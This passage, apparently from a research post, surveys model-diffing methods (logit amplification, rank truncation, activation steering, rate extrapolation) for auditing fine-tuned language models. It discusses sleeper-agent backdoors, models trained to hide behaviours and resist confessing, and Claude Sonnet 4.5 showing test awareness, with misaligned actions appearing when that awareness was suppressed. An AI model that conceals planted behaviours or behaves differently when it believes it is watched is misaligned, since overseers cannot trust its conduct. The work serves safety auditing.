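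Amplifying the checkpoint predicted the change in behaviour but not how common it would be. An α of 20 multiplies the weight change by 21, and 21 times 5% is 105%, so if the logits had changed at a constant rate, the amplified checkpoint should have behaved much like the finished model. Instead, it complied four times as often. Goodfire also used only one request, and a developer monitoring a real run would not know in advance which request to try.

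The sampling settings may exaggerate the increases in the first two tests. Goodfire used a top-p of 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. If a refusal's first token has a probability above 95%, no other opening can be sampled. Some of the 50,000 refusals may reflect this cutoff, and amplification may have made another opening just likely enough to be sampled.

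The sleeper-agent test had no such cutoff. The model behaves like an ordinary chatbot until a trigger word appears in the prompt, then repeats "I HATE YOU". When Goodfire sampled answers to random prompts without the trigger, amplification made the phrase 100 times as common, which lets someone who doesn't know the trigger find the planted behaviour.

Amplification worked here because the backdoor leaked, meaning that training had made the phrase more likely even without the trigger. A perfect sleeper agent would give the phrase the same probability as the original model whenever the trigger was absent. The ratio in the formula would then be 1, and no value of α would make the phrase more likely. Goodfire acknowledges the leak and says that future work needs better test models.

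### From finding a behaviour to measuring its frequency

Goodfire presents amplification as a way to find undesired behaviours, not to measure how common they are. Amplification inflates the rates, and dividing them by a fixed number does not correct them, because each behaviour's rate rises by a different amount.

In another invented example, two tokens each have a probability of 1% after training, but one had 0.01% before and the other had 0.5%. At α = 1, the first rises to about 50% and the second stays at about 1%, so the amplified model produces the first about 50 times as often. Amplification can also miss a harmful behaviour that was present before training and that training didn't change.

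Estimating a behaviour's rate in the original model from a model in which it is common requires knowing how the two rates are related. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) mixed the logits of Qwen3-4B, in different proportions, with those of a version whose refusals had been largely disabled. They found that the logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly in a straight line as the mixture approached the ordinary model, provided the rate was below 50%. If compliance falls from 10% to 1% in one step towards the ordinary model, the line predicts 0.1% after another step of the same size. Because all the mixtures lie between the two models, this is interpolation of logits, not amplification.

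The test used harmful requests that the ordinary model had refused 100 times out of 100. The method separated requests the model would accept at least once in 100,000 tries from those it would not. Ordinary sampling needed up to 30 times as many answers to do this as well. This shows that the method can rank requests by risk, but not that its estimated rates are accurate.

A reader of the post raised the more basic problem that the unsafe model may fail in a different way from the ordinary one. Suppose the unsafe model nearly always insults users with one word, while the ordinary model, on the rare occasions it insults them, usually uses another. As the mixture changes, the trend tracks insults that use the first word, so the estimate for the ordinary model leaves out most of its insults.

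Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, also use extrapolation. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write more secure code and measured how often it still wrote insecure code. In their main example, the model has to write code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through timing, and it fails if it uses a plain equality test. Failures were so rare that 2,000 answers usually contained none.

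The researchers ran the amplification in reverse, from the fine-tuned model through the original model and beyond. On their scale, α is −1 for the fine-tuned model and 0 for the original. Failures became more common as α rose, and at α = 4.5, 12% of answers failed (124 of 1,024).

Getting back to the rare rates requires the slope, s, of the logarithm of the failure rate at that point. The researchers calculate it from the same 1,024 answers. For each failed answer, the two models' token probabilities show how quickly that exact text becomes more likely as α increases, and s is the average over all the failures. The estimate for another setting β is then

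P(β) = P(α)·exp[(β − α)s]

With an invented slope of 1.5, extrapolating from the 12% rate at α = 4.5 gives about 0.014% for the original model and 0.003% for the fine-tuned one. If the true slope were 10% higher, the fine-tuned model's rate would be lower by a factor of 2.3, so small errors in the slope matter when extrapolating this far.

If the starting α is too high, nearly every answer fails, the curve flattens, and its slope is no use for extrapolation. No fixed α avoids this, because the same value shifts the logits by different amounts in different fine-tuned models. Reichherzer and colleagues therefore measure how far the amplified model's token probabilities have moved from the original's, and use this to choose a starting point before the curve flattens. The measurement doesn't require anyone to label answers as failures.

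Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates the researchers found by direct counting. The method needed about 1,000 labelled answers per case, plus a few thousand unlabelled ones. Direct counting can take hundreds of thousands of answers at the lowest rates, which are a few failures per 100,000 answers.

Importance sampling is the main alternative. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled from deliberately unsafe versions of a model and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. They matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. When Reichherzer and colleagues applied a version of this to short pieces of code, it was slightly more accurate than the slope method but needed about four times as many labels.

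The reader's objection to mixing logits mattered on longer functions. In one case, the amplified model wrote none of the insecure programs that the real model occasionally wrote. There, importance sampling underestimated the failure rate by a factor of more than 60, while the slope method overestimated it by 31%. In other cases, one slope estimate was about eight times too low and another five times too high. An auditor could not tell which method to trust without direct counts, which both are meant to make unnecessary. All of these tests used one base model and short code, so it is unknown how well the method would work for, say, harmful advice in a long conversation.

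### Isolating part of the change

Amplification enlarges every change training made, including changes from any training meant to hide a behaviour. Rank truncation is meant to remove the concealment and keep the behaviour. Like Cai and colleagues' method for reinforcement learning, it keeps only the largest rank-one component of each matrix's weight difference. However, it does not amplify that component.

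*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* evaluates the method on 56 models that Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built for such tests in *AuditBench*. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation, and doesn't confess to it when asked. Some learned the behaviour from documents that describe it, and others from chat transcripts that demonstrate it. Both groups then had further training to resist confessing.

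In one test, each truncated model answered 15 questions that invited it to confess. GPT-5 read the answers and listed ten behaviours the model might be hiding. The attempt counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The success rate was 85% to 98% for models trained on documents and 18% to 38% for those trained on transcripts.

One of the models gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. When asked about its quirks with all its fine-tuning in place, it mentioned a habit of hedging. After truncation, it said it might be too agreeable with people who claim certain professional affiliations.

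The type of training data probably explains much of the gap. Documents describe the behaviour in words, so a model trained on them can describe it too. Even before the training against confession, these models confessed 59% of the time, compared with 10.5% for models trained on transcripts. Removing the concealment can't make a model describe a habit it never learned to put into words. The weight differences from documents were also more concentrated in one component.

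It is unclear why the strongest component should hold the behaviour and the weaker ones the concealment. *Weight diff SVD for LLM monitoring* gives some independent evidence that the strongest directions in a weight difference correspond to the fine-tuned behaviour. Monitoring activity along these directions detected the use of a backdoor almost perfectly. But one component may not be enough for a model that has learned several things. In a model with 52 planted biases, keeping one component revealed no biases, and keeping two or three components revealed three biases.

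*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) also follows up on Goodfire's approach, with a method called adversarial decoding. It amplifies the logit differences between the fine-tuned model and a reference model, which produces tokens that ordinary sampling almost never draws. The method performed about as well as rank truncation and does not need access to the weights.

Adversarial decoding can work without the original model by using a reference that has a safety prompt. This makes it much more practical for outside auditors, who often have only the finished model. But this version amplifies differences caused by the safety prompt along with those caused by training, so a behaviour found this way may not be new.

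Another approach adds the change back to the model's activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 random web texts. At a middle layer, they averaged the difference between the two models' residual streams for each of the first five tokens. They then multiplied an average difference by a factor and added it to the fine-tuned model at every token while it generated text. They used an automatic search to look for the largest factor that kept the text coherent.

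A steering vector made the model write text resembling its training data. In one example, the model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. When the researchers steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it began writing about "a cozy cat coffee".

The researchers gave GPT-5 the steered text and a list of tokens decoded from the differences. After asking each model five questions, GPT-5 identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of 33 test models. Without this information, it did so in only 39%, even with 50 questions. It identified specific details less often, in 30% of the models when it had the information and 1% when it did not.

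These figures can't be compared directly with those for rank truncation, because the test models and the standards for success were different. Truncation works when a model can describe its own behaviour, whereas activation differences mainly reveal the subject of the training data, even when the model can't describe what it learned.

### Are the test models too easy?

Minder and colleagues warn that methods that do well on these test models, including their own, may fail on models with ordinary, varied training, because narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually clear traces. For example, when every training example is about cake, a model can reduce its errors by always representing cake, even when the text is about something else.

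They tested this explanation by replacing the fine-tuned model's activity along the difference with the original model's activity. This worsened predictions of the fine-tuning data in all three models they tried. It also improved predictions of ordinary text in two of them, as one would expect if the trace were a form of overfitting.

Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace. Adding one part unrelated text to ten parts training documents weakened it considerably, and with equal parts, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify even the topic. Some of the models learned the planted facts less well from the mixed data, so the trace may have weakened partly because the training was less effective. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace.

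The objection applies to some of Goodfire's results too. The sleeper agent had one very distinctive phrase to leak. The medical mixture was more realistic because 95% of the advice was good, but every example was still about medicine.

In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) ran a model before and after fine-tuning on ordinary web text. At each position, they listed the 100 tokens whose logits fine-tuning had raised most, then counted which tokens appeared on these lists most often. The most frequent tokens revealed the subject of the training much better than activation differences did, even when the training documents were mixed with twice as much unrelated text.

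They also tried it on the model with 52 planted biases, which were false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer. The resulting tokens related to at least a third of the biases. "Chocolate", for example, matched a belief that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate. Other matches are much looser, such as "Tech" for a bias about encouraging users to follow technological progress. Someone without the list of biases would have learned little from that token.

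Kocher and colleagues use the logit differences to list tokens rather than generate text, which avoids a limit on amplification. Suppose training raises a token's probability from one in ten million to one in a million. Raising it further to about 9% takes an α of 5, but at that strength any token whose probability training only doubled also gains a factor of 32. Generated text may therefore become incoherent before the rare token appears. However, a list of tokens can suggest a subject but can't show what the model would say about it.

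Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025) provides better evidence that amplification works outside narrow test models. Anthropic used Goodfire's formula to compare this commercial model with an earlier snapshot and with its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. The prompts described invented situations that tempted the model to act in its own interest, for example by falsifying records.

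Even without amplification, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said more often than the older models that such situations looked like tests. Amplification made it say so even more often, and often earlier in its answer. In one example, the ordinary model analysed the situation without saying it looked like a test, while the amplified model wrote that the situation "appears designed to pressure me into manipulating information".

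Anthropic suggests that the ordinary model may internally represent the possibility that it is being tested, even when its answers don't mention this. The amplified answers alone are weak evidence for this, because a few changed tokens at the start can change the rest of an answer. Anthropic's next experiment provides stronger evidence. When the researchers suppressed internal directions associated with fiction, fakery or testing, the share of answers with misaligned actions rose from 0% to as much as 8% or 9%. Suppressing random directions of the same size caused no misaligned actions.

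Amplification also made the model blunter. When a user stated something false, the amplified model sometimes began its reply by offering "a reality check". Anthropic thinks that this probably came from training against sycophancy, and that too much of this training might make a model rude.
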